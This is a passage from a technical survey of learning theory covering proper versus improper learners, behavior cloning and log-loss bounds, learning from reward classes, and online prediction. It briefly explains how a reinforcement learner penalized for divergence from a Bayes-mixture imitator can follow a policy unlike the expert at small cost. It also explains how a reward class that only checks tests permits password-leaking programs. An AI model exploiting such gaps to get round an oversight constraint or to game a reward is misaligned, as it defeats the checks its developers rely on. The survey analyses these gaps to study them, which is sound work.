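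*Refining the Sample Complexity of Comparative Learning* (Ashkezari and Urner, 2025) separates improper learners from those that must return a rule from the benchmark class, as distillation requires. Rahmanian Ashkezari's (2025) master's thesis of the same title gives the details. For an arbitrary ERM over the benchmark class, the two bounds have the same form, but v is replaced by a dimension that equals the benchmark class's VC dimension when there are two labels. Knowing the source class therefore doesn't help if the ERM is badly chosen.

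Whether a better proper learner needs 1/ε or 1/ε² examples depends on mutual stars. A mutual star is a set of two or more points with a source rule that no benchmark rule matches on the whole set, although for each point, some benchmark rule agrees with the source rule at every other point. The learner can't avoid a mistake on such a set, so it has to find the rarest point and make the mistake there. If the smallest star has k points, this takes at least order 1/(kε²) examples. If there is no star, then for each source rule and any finite set of inputs, the same benchmark rule is best whatever the probabilities, so the learner only has to identify the source rule approximately.

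The table gives the conditions from the thesis for two labels. "Disputed inputs" are those on which some benchmark rules disagree.

| Examples needed | Improper learner | Learner that must return a benchmark rule |
|---|---|---|
| Order 1/ε is enough, up to logarithms | The source class has finite VC dimension, or the benchmark class has finite diameter | There is no star, the domain is countable, and the source class has finite VC dimension on the disputed inputs |
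| At least order 1/ε² | The source class can label in every way arbitrarily large sets on which two benchmark rules always disagree | There is a star |
| No number is enough | The mutual VC dimension is infinite | There is no star, and the source class has infinite VC dimension on the disputed inputs |

Some pairs with a star are also impossible for proper learners, even with two labels and a source class that contains only "always 1". In one example, the points come in blocks of 2, 4, 6 and so on, and each benchmark rule labels half of one block 1 and everything else 0. (The thesis has the rules label the other blocks 1, but then a proper learner could succeed by returning a rule from a block outside its sample.) If the data are uniform on half of a block, some benchmark rule is perfect, but a proper learner has to guess which unseen points are in that half. As with the Cantor class, no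 number of examples is enough for all block sizes. An improper learner can return "always 1" without any data. That rule is also available to the proper learner, so its only difficulty is rounding the rule to a benchmark rule without knowing the distribution.

Even with enough inputs, the search may be too slow. The hardness result of Koch and colleagues for small decision trees applies to a learner that has a full description of the target, so distilling a known model into a small tree is hard in general. Boix-Adserà avoids this by assuming that the source is a neural network that computes a decision tree. For each path down from the root, some weighted sum of the network's internal activations must also indicate whether an input follows that path. If the inputs are uniformly distributed, an algorithm that reads the activations can then recover an equivalent tree of the same size in polynomial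 time. For other distributions, the time may grow exponentially with the depth of the tree. In experiments, Boix-Adserà used the method to extract trees from networks trained to compute them.

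## Imitation from recorded demonstrations: what a policy from the expert class can guarantee

A policy and its environment determine a distribution over trajectories, where a trajectory lists every state and action in one episode. An imitator does well if its trajectories have nearly the same distribution as the expert's. When actions are discrete, imitation is therefore a form of density estimation in which the candidates are the trajectory distributions of the policies in the expert class Π. H is the horizon, the number of steps in an episode.

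Text generation is a special case of imitation learning. The state is the text so far, each action adds one token (a word or part of a word), and behavior cloning becomes next-token prediction, the standard method for pretraining language models.

### Behavior cloning as maximum likelihood

Behavior cloning with log-loss returns the policy in Π with the smallest total of −log π(a | s) over all recorded steps, where π(a | s) is the probability that policy π gives to the recorded action a in state s. The probability of a trajectory is the product of these action probabilities and the environment's probabilities, such as the chance that action a in state s leads to the next state. The environment's probabilities are the same for every policy, so they don't affect which policy makes the recordings most probable. Log-loss cloning is therefore maximum likelihood estimation over trajectory distributions,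 and it can be done without knowing how the environment works. It is proper because it returns a single policy from Π.

The squared Hellinger distance between two trajectory distributions p and q is

D² = sum over all trajectories of (√p − √q)²

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no trajectory in common. When the total reward of an episode is between 0 and 1, the imitator's execution error is at most the total variation distance between its trajectories and the expert's, and that distance is at most D.

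In their 2024 paper on behavior cloning, Foster and colleagues showed that if the expert belongs to a finite class Π, log-loss cloning on n recorded trajectories satisfies, with probability at least 1−δ,

D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n

The bound follows from comparing the probability that a wrong policy gives to a recorded trajectory with the probability that the expert gives it. If the policies are at squared distance D², the square root of the ratio of the first probability to the second has expected value 1 − D²/2. Over n independent trajectories, the product of these square roots has expected value at most e^(−nD²/2). By Markov's inequality, this also bounds the chance that the wrong policy fits the recordings at least as well as the expert does. We multiply this by the number of policies, set the result equal to δ, and solve for D² to get the bound. H does not appear because a trajectory counts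 as one example however many steps it has.

With a million policies, 10,000 recordings and 95% confidence, D² is at most 2 × 16.8/10,000, or about 0.0034. The imitator therefore loses at most about 0.06 of reward.

For a deterministic expert, Foster and colleagues prove that the loss is at most 4D², which lowers the figure to about 0.014. The imitator and the expert pass through the same states until the imitator first deviates, so the loss is at most the probability that it deviates at all. Foster and colleagues also ran experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, varying the episode length while keeping the range of total reward fixed. The loss for a given number of recordings did not grow with episode length.

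### Where the horizon returns

Earlier theory was more pessimistic. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that if the reward at each step is at most 1, an imitator that errs with probability ε per step can lose reward of order εH², because one mistake can lose the reward from every later step. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) proved that in environments with a finite set S of states and a separate rule for each step, behavior cloning of a deterministic expert loses at most order |S|H²/n. No learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor, even if it can consult the expert during its own episodes. For stochastic experts, log-loss cloning comes within a factor of log n of the same limit.

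These results are consistent with the bound of Foster and colleagues. One factor of H comes from the total reward, which now ranges up to H. The other comes from the size of the class, since choosing among k rules separately at each step gives k^H policies. With 1,000 rules to choose from, 10,000 recordings and the total reward again between 0 and 1, the bound on the loss is about 0.04 if the policy uses one rule at every step and about 0.37 if it has a separate rule for each of 100 steps. Properness hardly matters in the setting of Rajaraman and colleagues, because their class already contains every rule that maps a step and a state to a distribution over actions.

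The horizon also matters if the expert's actions are noisy and the goal is to recover the policy behind them. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) adapts log-loss cloning to a known noise process that corrupts each action with probability η. Its bound on D² contains the factor (1−η)^(−H−2). Over 100 steps, this factor is about 190 with 5% noise and about 46,000 with 10% noise.

### Mixing the policies instead of choosing one

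A Bayes mixture is an improper alternative. It starts with equal weights on all policies in Π and multiplies each weight by the probability that the policy gave to the recorded actions. At the start of each episode, it draws a policy with probability proportional to its weight and follows that policy to the end. Averaging the policies' action probabilities at every step gives the same distribution over trajectories, if the mixture also updates the weights for the actions taken so far in the episode.

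As with logistic regression, the mixture's total log-loss in predicting n trajectories one after another exceeds the best policy's by at most log|Π|, whatever the horizon. For a million policies, this bound is 13.8. Averaging the mixtures from all n rounds gives one imitator whose Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the expert, the expected extra log-loss per trajectory, is on average at most log|Π|/n. With 10,000 recordings, its expected loss of reward is at most 0.026. A similar calculation for log-loss cloning, the proper learner, gives a bound of 0.054, about twice as large.

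Foster and colleagues also prove lower bounds that match the rates for log-loss cloning on some classes of just two policies. These bounds hold for every learner, proper or improper. Suppose two deterministic policies differ only in a state that an episode reaches with probability 1/n. A set of n recorded episodes misses that state about 37% of the time, and then no learner can tell which policy the expert follows.

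Properness can be a much greater disadvantage in particular classes. With one step and a deterministic expert, imitation is ordinary classification, so the Cantor class still separates proper from improper learners. But the Bayes mixture with equal initial weights does not predict "star everywhere", as the improper learner does. On the 100-point domain, after ten distinct points labeled with stars, it still predicts a name at an unseen point with probability 50/90, and its expected error is 44%, the same as a proper learner's.

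Requiring a policy from the class is also a greater disadvantage if the goal is a small log-loss. Suppose one policy takes a certain action with probability 0.1%, another never takes it, and the expert follows the first. In 100 one-step recordings, the action is absent about 90% of the time, and maximum likelihood then picks the policy that never takes it. That policy's KL divergence from the expert is infinite, although it loses at most 0.001 of reward. The mixture keeps weight on both policies, so its divergence stays small.

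The same caution is a drawback when another system optimizes against the mixture. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) examines reinforcement learners that are penalized for their KL divergence from an imitator. If the mixture gives a policy a weight of one in a million, a learner that follows this policy has a KL divergence from the mixture of at most 13.8 nats, however long the episode lasts and however unlike the expert the policy is. The paper recommends a more pessimistic imitator. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes one that gives each action the lowest probability that any leading policy assigns to it. If the leading policies give an action probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the imitator takes it with probability 0.3. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator queries the expert with the remaining probability.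 Its rule is therefore not a member of the class, and is incomplete without an expert to query.

### When the expert is outside the class

A robot's policy may lack information that its human demonstrator had, and a small language model can't represent everything in its training text. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study imitation when Π does not contain the expert. Let opt be the smallest squared Hellinger distance between the expert and any policy in Π. They look for guarantees of the form

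D² ≤ C · opt + (a term that vanishes as n grows)

where C is called the approximation factor. It plays the same role as the factors of 3 and 2 for total variation in density estimation. A proper learner can never get below opt, however many recordings it has.

An improper learner can sometimes match an expert that no policy in Π matches. Suppose the expert passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right half the time, while Π contains only "always left" and "always right". Each policy can lose half of the reward, but an equal mixture of the two copies the expert exactly. The Bayes mixture does not settle on equal weights, though. Suppose each policy has a 1% chance of choosing the other side, so that no recording rules either one out. If 5,050 of 10,000 recordings go left, the Bayes weights favor the left policy by 99^100 to 1. A learner would have to fit the weights directly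 to find the nearly equal mixture.

### How log-loss magnifies a small misfit

Without further assumptions, log-loss cloning has no finite approximation factor. If the best policy gives probability zero to an action the expert takes once in a million episodes, one recording of that action makes the policy's log-loss infinite.

The factor can still be of order H when every probability is moderate. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*, give an example with a single parameter θ between 0 and 1. For H = 10,000, it works as follows:

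- In a common context, the expert's tokens are fair coin flips between 0 and 1. The model gives 1 a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−θ/100)).
- In a rare context, with probability 1/10,000, the expert always writes 1. The model gives 1 a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−θ)).

Setting θ = 0 reproduces the common context perfectly and fails only in the rare one, so it loses at most 0.0001 of reward. But raising θ to 1 reduces the log-loss by about 0.38 on each rare token. A rare trajectory has 10,000 tokens and occurs once in 10,000 trajectories, so the average reduction is about 0.38 per trajectory. In the common context, the change increases the log-loss by only about 0.125 per trajectory. The maximum likelihood estimate is therefore θ = 1, even with unlimited data.

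The model now writes 1 with probability 0.5025 in the common context, which shifts the expected number of 1s in a trajectory by half a standard deviation. A reward that depends on this number can fall by about 0.2. The squared Hellinger distance is about 300 times its value at θ = 0. The model also gets the rare context wrong, since it almost never writes 10,000 1s in a row.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the factor for log-loss cloning is at most of order H log(W)/δ, where W bounds how many times more probable any action can be under the expert than under a policy in Π. For H = 100, W = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this is about 14,000. The 1/δ term arises because a trajectory too rare to matter may appear in the sample by chance, and its log-loss can then outweigh that of all the others.

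Two changes make log-loss more robust. In the first, the learner trains several policies on separate parts of the data and uses the rest to choose among them with a bounded comparison. This removes the 1/δ and lowers the figure to about 700. The second applies when the expert's action probabilities are available, as when distilling a large model into a smaller one. The learner blends a little of the expert into each policy while computing the loss, but still returns an unblended policy from Π. This replaces W, which appears only inside a logarithm, with a quantity of order Hn. If the data is split as before, the factor is of order H up to logarithms.

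### A different yardstick

Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026) prove in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* that log-loss cloning has an approximation factor that does not grow with H if error is measured in KL divergence instead of squared Hellinger distance. The KL divergence between trajectory distributions is the sum of the expected divergences at each step, and log-loss training minimizes this sum. But changing the measure does not change the policy that the learner returns. In the example with rare contexts, every θ has a KL divergence of at least 0.31 from the expert, so being close to the best θ guarantees little about reward.

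Proper learners have a weaker guarantee than improper ones when error is measured by KL divergence from the expert. Xu and colleagues use a class of two coins, with probabilities of heads of 1/4 and 3/4, and an expert whose coin is almost fair. Given n = 10,000 tosses, any proper learner has, for at least one of two such experts, at least a one in three chance of choosing the worse coin, whose divergence is 0.0022 higher than the better coin's. This excess is of order 1/√n, and it grows in proportion to H in a version with H steps. The averaged Bayes mixture, which is improper, has an expected excess of at most log(2)/n, or 0.00007, for any H.

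Xu and colleagues also state that proper learners can have an estimation error of order H² log|Π|/n in some classes. Their lower bound is proportional to H²G², where G bounds the log-ratio between the expert's and a policy's probabilities at one step, but the proof holds only when HG is below 4. The lower bound therefore does not show that the error grows with the square of the horizon.

### The ρ-estimator

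The ρ-estimator, which Yannick Baraud and Lucien Birgé developed with Mathieu Sart, prevents a few trajectories from dominating the comparison. To compare policy π with a challenger π′, it assigns each recorded trajectory the score

(√p′ − √p) / (√p′ + √p)

where p and p′ are the probabilities of the recorded actions under π and π′. Each score lies between −1 and 1. The learner returns the policy in Π whose total score against its strongest challenger is lowest.

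In the example above, the common trajectories favor θ = 0 over θ = 1 by about 0.03 on average. The rare ones favor θ = 1, but by at most 1 each, which contributes only 0.0001 to the average. The estimator therefore prefers θ = 0. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, for every finite class, it satisfies

D² ≤ constant × (log(|Π|/δ)/n + opt)

The estimator is proper, so neither properness nor a lack of information in the recordings forces the error to grow with H. The difficulty is computational, because the learner has to find a policy that does well against every challenger, and each score depends on the product of H probabilities. This search is easy for a short list of policies, which is how the robust version of log-loss uses the ρ-estimator. For a large parameterized class, it is generally not a convex problem.

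### The next-token barrier

Rohatgi and colleagues then ask whether a better per-token loss could do as well. They consider any learner that chooses its rules one step at a time, in order, using only the expert's behavior up to the current step and its own earlier choices. This includes every method that minimizes a sum of per-step losses when each step has its own rule.

For some class and some expert, such a learner has an expected D² of at least order H times opt, even if it knows the expert's action probabilities exactly. It must choose its early rules before it knows which later behavior they need to fit. The theorem applies only to proper learners, since an improper learner that knew these probabilities could copy the expert at every step. The construction has opt = 2^(−H), so at H = 100 even H times opt is negligible. The theorem rules out a general guarantee better than order H for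 these methods, but does not show that they lose much reward.

### What fast algorithms can achieve

To study running time, Rohatgi and colleagues use autoregressive linear models. These models give each possible next token a score θ·φ, where φ is a known list of d features of the text so far and the candidate token. They then sample a token with probability proportional to e^score, using the same θ at every step. Minimizing log-loss is a convex problem for these models, so a fast proper learner achieves a factor of order H.

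If a standard cryptographic assumption holds, no polynomial-time learner can reduce the factor to a constant. The assumption concerns random bit strings, each labeled by whether a secret subset of its bits has an odd sum. Some of the labels are wrong, and the assumption is that no algorithm within a certain time limit can distinguish the labels from coin flips. Rohatgi and colleagues spread the information in each label over H tokens, so that every token is nearly a fair coin flip. They conclude that no polynomial-time learner achieves a factor of e^((log max(d, H))^(1−c)), for any constant c > 0. This expression grows more slowly than any fixed power of H or d, so the result does not rule out a factor such as √H. The result also applies to improper learners, but not to learners that see the expert's action probabilities.

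For two possible tokens, Rohatgi and colleagues found an improper learner that does better than log-loss:

1. Cut each sequence into blocks of K tokens.
2. For each block, approximate the probability of its tokens by a linear function in a much larger space of features. The search for a ρ-estimator then becomes a problem that gradient methods can solve.
3. Join the predictors for the H/K blocks.

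Each block has a constant approximation factor, so the whole sequence has a factor of order H/K. The output is improper because functions in the larger space need not correspond to any θ, and different blocks may use different functions. As with 3-term DNF formulas, a larger set of possible outputs makes the search easier.

The running time is polynomial when K and the bounds on the lengths of θ and φ are constant, but it grows steeply with K. If both lengths are at most 1, H = 100 and the accuracy is 0.01, the expression for the number of sequences is about 6 × 10^9 for K = 2 and 10^29 for K = 5, ignoring constants in the exponent. The factor H/K is still proportional to H when K is constant.

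In November 2026, Jiang and colleagues showed that a proper learner can do better. For two tokens, their polynomial-time algorithm returns a single θ with a factor of order min(d, √H). When d is larger than √H, the algorithm follows the gradient of the log-loss but gives less weight to trajectories with unusually large gradients. Ignoring these trajectories completely could discard useful evidence, so the algorithm adds back the ordinary gradient multiplied by a small τ. If the trajectories that the best policy cannot explain have probability α, this leaves an error of order α/τ + τHα. Setting τ = 1/√H makes the two terms equal and gives an error of order √H · α. When d is smaller, the algorithm fits θ to many combinations of data blocks, some of which contain no exceptional trajectories, and selects a good fit with the ρ-estimator's comparison.

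The table shows the effect of these factors when H = 100 and opt = 0.0001. It assumes unlimited data and d above 10, and ignores constants and logarithms.

| Learner | Output | Approximation factor | Bound on reward loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust log-loss | Member of Π | H = 100 | 0.10 |
| Kernel relaxation with K = 5 | Any predictor | H/K = 20 | 0.045 |
| Reweighted gradients | Member of Π | √H = 10 | 0.032 |
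| ρ-estimator, no fast algorithm known | Member of Π | 1 | 0.010 |

Jiang and colleagues also proved that fast proper learners cannot improve on √H by more than a constant factor in every dimension, unless fast randomized algorithms can solve all problems in NP. In their construction, θ assigns labels to the vertices of a graph, and each context shows one edge and a sign. The expert flips a coin biased toward the sign by an amount of order 1/√H. A model in the class can reproduce the bias only if its labels satisfy a constraint on that edge. If some labeling satisfies every constraint, opt is of order 1/√H. If every labeling violates most constraints, every θ gets the bias wrong in a fixed share of contexts, and H tokens are enough to reveal the mistake. A learner with a factor well below √H would therefore distinguish the two kinds of graph, which is NP-hard.

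The lower bound also covers learners that draw a new θ for each sequence independently of the context, because if every θ fails a test with at least some minimum probability, so does any mixture of them. It does not cover other improper learners. For example, a learner that reads the sign from the context can reproduce the bias and ignore the graph. Jiang and colleagues leave open whether fast improper learners can beat √H in general.

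## Matching the expert's success without modeling the expert

Log-loss cloning has good guarantees when the expert belongs to a small class. But a math question can have millions of correct solutions that differ in approach, wording and punctuation, and a small class may not capture which one a particular person would write. Joshi and colleagues assume instead that the learner knows a small class of reward functions, each of which specifies how good every answer is. Their learner can then do nearly as well as the expert without being able to predict the expert's answers.

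### Two assumptions about the same recordings

Each example is a question and one answer from the expert. A reward function gives every answer to every question a reward between 0 and 1, but the learner never observes these rewards. The value of a policy is its expected reward on a fresh question. With probability at least 1−δ, the learner must return a policy whose value is at most ε below the expert's.

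Behavior cloning assumes that the expert belongs to a known class Π and allows any reward function, whereas Joshi and colleagues assume that the true reward function belongs to a known class R and allow any expert.

A small R can permit a huge number of experts. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers and R contains two functions, one that accepts only "no" and one that accepts both answers. If the second function is the true one, every policy is optimal. With 20 questions, about a million policies give each question a fixed answer, and infinitely many others randomize.

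In the other direction, a small Π yields a small R if the expert is optimal. Each policy in Π defines a reward function that accepts exactly the answers the policy might give. A learner that does well under the function defined by the expert's policy rarely gives an answer that the expert would not, so it also does well under the true reward. For optimal experts, assuming that R is small is therefore weaker than assuming that Π is small. The argument does not cover experts who make mistakes.

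### Why maximum likelihood fails

To use maximum likelihood with a reward class R, the learner first needs a class of policies. A natural choice is the set of all policies that are optimal under some function in R. Suppose the strict function is the true one, so the expert always answers "no", and the learner has 1,000 recordings from 100,000 equally likely questions. The policy class includes one that answers "no" to the recorded questions and "yes" to all the others, because the lenient function accepts every answer. This policy fits the recordings perfectly, so maximum likelihood may return it, although it is right on at most 1% of questions. The same failure can occur with any number of recordings if there are enough questions.

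A second choice has one policy for each reward function, which picks uniformly among the answers that the function accepts. Suppose there is one question and two reward functions. The first function accepts answer A and 99 others. The second, which is the true one, accepts A and 100 answers that the first rejects. The expert always answers A. The first policy gives A a probability of 1/100 and the second gives it 1/101, so however many recordings it has, maximum likelihood chooses the first policy, which is right 1% of the time.

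### A learner that weights reward functions

A simple alternative is to keep every reward function that accepts all the recorded answers, and give the answer that most of them accept. In ordinary classification, each mistake by this vote eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, but when several answers can be correct, a mistake may eliminate very few.

For example, suppose there are ten yes-or-no questions and 21 reward functions. The true function accepts only "yes". Each of the other 20 accepts "no" on every question and "yes" on all but one, and each question has two functions that reject "yes". On the first question, "no" gets 20 votes and "yes" gets 19, so the learner wrongly answers "no". The expert's "yes" then eliminates only the two functions that reject "yes" on that question. "No" therefore keeps a one-vote lead on each later question, and the learner gets all ten wrong.

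Joshi and colleagues fix this by weighting the votes. When the expert is always correct and every answer is either right or wrong, their learner works as follows:

1. Give every reward function a weight of 1.
2. For each question, choose the answer whose supporters have the largest total weight.
3. After seeing the expert's answer, set the weight of every function that rejects it to zero.
4. Double the weight of every function that accepts the expert's answer but rejects the learner's.

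The learner takes the last step without knowing whether its own answer was wrong. In the example, the step doubles the weight of the true function after each mistake, so the learner makes at most two mistakes instead of ten.

The total weight never increases. The learner chose the answer with the most weight behind it, so the functions that accept only its answer weigh at least as much as those that accept only the expert's. Step 3 removes the first group, and step 4 doubles the weight of the second. Every mistake doubles the weight of the true function, and that weight cannot exceed the initial total of |R|. The learner therefore makes at most log₂|R| mistakes, or 19 for a million functions, however many questions it faces.

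To obtain a single policy from m recordings, the learner goes through them once and saves the voting rule it used at each step. For every new question, it draws one of the m saved rules at random. If the expert is optimal, the value of this policy is, with probability at least 1−δ, below the expert's by at most

(16 log|R| + 12 log(2/δ)) / m

With logarithms to base 2, this bound is about 0.04 for a million reward functions, 10,000 recordings and 95% confidence. It does not depend on how many answers are possible or correct. But a direct implementation stores a weight for every reward function, so its time and memory grow exponentially with the number of parameters in a reward model.

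If the expert is not optimal, the learner changes the weights more gently, according to how far each answer falls short of the best one. Let Δ be a known bound on how far the expert's value is below the highest possible one. The learner's loss relative to the expert is then of order

√(Δ log|R| / m) + log|R| / m

apart from terms that depend on δ. For the same class and number of recordings, and ignoring constants, the first term is about 0.014 when Δ is 0.1, while the second is 0.002.

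Chakraborty and Ma (2026) prove in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* that a learner that gives one answer cannot avoid the slower rate. Suppose only one of two answers is correct, and the expert gives it 52% of the time. Guessing is right 50% of the time, so a learner that has to come within one percentage point of the expert must find out which answer the expert prefers. As with the biased coin, this takes order 1/ε² examples. A learner that may give two answers, and receives the reward of the better one, can give both. Chakraborty and Ma show that order (log|R| + log(1/δ))/ε examples are then enough for any expert.

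### Which class the output belongs to

R contains reward functions, but the learner returns a policy, so "proper" needs a new definition. Joshi and colleagues call a learner proper if, for any recordings, every answer its policy might give is optimal under a single function in R. Their learner is improper because it outputs a mixture of weighted votes, and even one weighted vote may give an answer to one question that is optimal only under some functions in R and an answer to the next that is optimal only under others.

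In the yes-or-no example, maximum likelihood fails because the likelihood does not depend on what a policy does on unrecorded questions. The requirement to be proper does not cause the failure, since the lenient function accepts everything and every policy is therefore proper. In the example with one question, the policy that always answers A is proper and always right. These failures of maximum likelihood therefore do not show that proper learning is harder.

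The narrower restriction to the two uniform policies does limit how well the learner can do, whatever the objective. If the expert always answers A, the recordings are the same whichever reward function is true. A learner that must return one of the two uniform policies therefore has an expected value of at most 0.505 under one of the two reward functions, even if it randomizes.

Joshi and colleagues also describe a proper learner that works for every finite R when the expert is optimal. It gives an answer that is correct under every reward function that fits the recordings, if there is one. Otherwise it gives an answer that is correct under one fixed function among them. It needs at most order |R| log(|R|/δ)/ε examples, and on some classes it needs a number proportional to |R| if the fixed function is chosen badly. They leave open whether another proper learner could succeed with order log|R|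 examples, as ERM does when every question has only one correct answer. The paper therefore proves a gap between its improper learner and two forms of maximum likelihood, but not between improper and proper learning in general.

The best known bounds for continuous reward classes also come from an improper learner. In *Multiscale Reward Hedging from Correct Demonstrations* (Dewasurendra, 2026), each reward function votes at several tolerances for every answer whose reward is within that tolerance of the best. For linear rewards with d parameters of bounded size, the learner's total loss is at most of order d, however many questions it answers. Earlier bounds for arbitrary menus of answers grew either with the logarithm of the number of questions or exponentially with d. Proper methods for this problem estimate one reward function and choose its best answer, but the answer that wins the vote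 may not be the best under any single linear reward. A better proper method may still exist, since these are all upper bounds.

### Infinite classes and several correct answers

The bound of order log|R| is useful only for finite classes. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies classes that may be infinite, where each hypothesis lists at most ℓ correct answers to each question. It compares learning from one correct answer per question with learning from the full list.

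Choosing a hypothesis that fits the recordings is not enough. If the correct answers are always 1 and 2, and the expert always says 2, a hypothesis that lists 2 and 3 as correct fits every recording. A learner that picks this hypothesis and answers 3 is always wrong.

For some classes, no learner succeeds from recordings. In one example with infinitely many questions, all but one of the hypotheses accept 1 on every question, along with either 2 or 3 depending on the question. The remaining hypothesis accepts 2 and 3 on every question but never 1. If the learner saw the full list of correct answers to a single question, it would know whether this last hypothesis is true, and could then always answer 2 if it is or 1 if it isn't. But recordings of an expert who never says 1 don't reveal whether 1 is correct. On a new question, 1 is wrong if the last hypothesis is true, and otherwise either 2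 or 3 is wrong and the learner can't tell which. Every learner, proper or improper, has an expected error close to 1/3 on some problem in this example, however many recordings it has.

Hanneke and colleagues prove that a class is learnable from recordings exactly when the intersections of up to ℓ+1 of its hypotheses are learnable from full lists. An intersection contains only the answers that are correct under all of its hypotheses. If the expert gives only such answers, the recordings are consistent with all of these hypotheses, so the learner has to find answers that are correct under all of them. In the example, intersecting the extra hypothesis with another hypothesis leaves one correct answer to each question, either 2 or 3. These answers can follow any pattern, so no learner can predict them on new questions.

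When the condition holds and the number of possible answers is finite, order 1/ε^ℓ recordings are enough for a given class, up to logarithmic factors. Some classes require that many even though order 1/ε full lists would be enough. With ℓ = 3 and an error of 5%, that is 8,000 recordings compared with 20 full lists, ignoring constants and logarithms. The learners in these theorems may return any predictor, so the lower bounds also apply to proper learners, but the upper bounds may not.

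Misspecification can make even a class of three hypotheses unlearnable. Suppose there is one question, and the hypotheses list {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} as the correct answers. The answers that are actually correct vary, with 2 and 3 correct two thirds of the time and only 1 correct otherwise. An expert who picks a correct answer at random gives each of the three answers equally often. Exchanging the roles of the answers produces two more problems in which the expert's answers have the same distribution, so a learner cannot tell the three problems apart. Each answer is wrong two thirds of the time in one problem and one third of the time in the other two, which averages to 4/9, so every learner has an error of at least 4/9 in some problem. In each problem, the best hypothesis has the wrong list only 1/3 of the time. The example adapts an argument in *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*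 (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David, 2026), where a learner that answers questions in rounds can fall behind the best of three hypotheses by an amount proportional to the number of rounds.

### The case for modeling the expert

A guarantee for a reward class R covers only the rewards in R. Suppose a learner is trained to write programs, and every function in R checks only whether a program passes certain tests. The expert's programs pass the tests and are also secure. A program that passes the tests but leaks passwords gets full reward from every function in R, so the guarantee allows the learner to return such programs every time.

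Cloning protects against this if the expert belongs to a small class of policies. It matches the whole distribution of the expert's answers, so its guarantee holds for every reward between 0 and 1, including those nobody wrote down. In the earlier calculation with a million policies and 10,000 recordings, the cloned policy would write insecure programs at most about 6 percentage points more often than the expert.

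Enlarging the reward class R offers partial protection. The guarantee of Joshi and colleagues holds for all the functions in R at once, and doubling |R| adds only 1 to log₂|R|. An engineer can therefore add many security checks without needing many more examples, but can include only the checks they think of beforehand.

Cloning can be impossible even where earning the reward is easy. Suppose each question has two possible answers, both correct, and there are twice as many equally likely questions as recordings. The expert has one fixed answer to each question, chosen arbitrarily. At least half of the questions are missing from the recordings, so for some expert the learner's expected total variation distance from the expert is at least 1/4. Yet any policy earns the full reward without data. Joshi and colleagues argue that for answering questions, the reward is usually what matters. When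 people disagree about the right answer, Joshi and colleagues would have a system express its uncertainty instead of reproducing the answers of a particular population.

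## Learning in rounds: online prediction and imitation with an expert to consult

An online learner works in rounds instead of receiving all its examples before it returns a predictor. In each round, it receives an example, predicts the label, and then sees the correct label. The examples need not come from a fixed distribution, and an adversary who knows the learner's algorithm may even choose them. In spam filtering, for example, spammers change their messages in response to what the filter blocks.

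### Mistakes and regret

*Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization* (Shalev-Shwartz, 2012) compares two strategies for making few mistakes in the realizable case. The first predicts with any rule in the hypothesis class H that fits all the answers so far. Each mistake eliminates at least one rule, so with 1,000 rules this strategy makes at most 999 mistakes. The second, the halving algorithm, predicts with the majority vote of the remaining rules. Each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so the algorithm makes at most log₂|H| mistakes, which means at most 9 for 1,000 rules.

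On any one question, the majority's answer is also the answer of some remaining rule. Requiring the learner to be proper therefore matters only if it must commit to a rule before it sees the question. Suppose there are 1,000 points and 1,000 rules, and each rule labels its own point 1 and every other point 0. If a proper learner commits to the rule for point 17, the adversary asks about point 17 and reveals the label 0. This eliminates only that rule, so the adversary can force 999 mistakes this way. Halving makes at most one mistake on this class, because its first mistake leaves only one rule.

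When no rule in H is always right, the usual measure is regret, which is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single rule in hindsight. A good learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, so its average loss approaches that of the best rule.

Thomas Cover showed that no deterministic learner can achieve this, even for a class that contains only "always 0" and "always 1". The adversary waits for each prediction and declares the opposite answer correct. The learner errs in all T rounds, while one of the two rules errs in at most T/2 of them, so the regret is at least T/2. The adversary uses only the learner's predictions, so the bound holds for improper learners too.

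Randomization avoids this problem if the adversary has to fix the answer before the learner's random draw. The expected regret can then be as low as √(T ln|H| / 2). For the two constant rules and 10,000 rounds, that is about 59, compared with 5,000 in Cover's argument. Hedge is one method that achieves regret of this order. It weights the rules by their past losses, as the Aggregating Algorithm does. In each round, the learner can draw one rule with probability proportional to its weight, so it needs only members of H.

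Randomization is not enough when a question has several acceptable labels and the learner sees only one of them. Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Feedback Online Learning*, prove that regret can grow in proportion to T even with two rules, one fewer than in the work of Pour and colleagues. Suppose the label shown in each round is a coin flip between 0 and 1. Either 0 is always acceptable and 1 is acceptable only when shown, or the reverse. The learner cannot tell which, so in one of the two cases it errs in at least a quarter of the rounds on average, although one constant rule never errs.

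### Online learners that use only members of the class

The Littlestone dimension L of a class is the number of mistakes an adversary can force the best deterministic learner to make in the realizable case, even if that learner is improper. For the class with 1,000 points it is 1. For thresholds on a line it is infinite, although their VC dimension is 1, because the adversary can keep asking about the midpoint of the interval that still contains the cut-off and declare every answer wrong.

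A proper learner's mistakes also depend on the dual Helly number K, the smallest number of examples that is always enough to prove that no member of the class fits a labeling. An adversary can force K−1 mistakes by choosing a labeling that no member fits everywhere, though for every K−1 of its points there is a member that fits them. In each round the learner must commit to a member of the class, and the adversary asks about a point where that member disagrees with the labeling. In the class with 1,000 points, the labeling is 0 everywhere and K is 1,000, which gives the 999 mistakes.

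*Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax* proves that L and K are the only obstacles. A deterministic proper learner can always succeed with at most

4LK ln(2K)

mistakes, and some classes require order LK. The best earlier bound was K^L.

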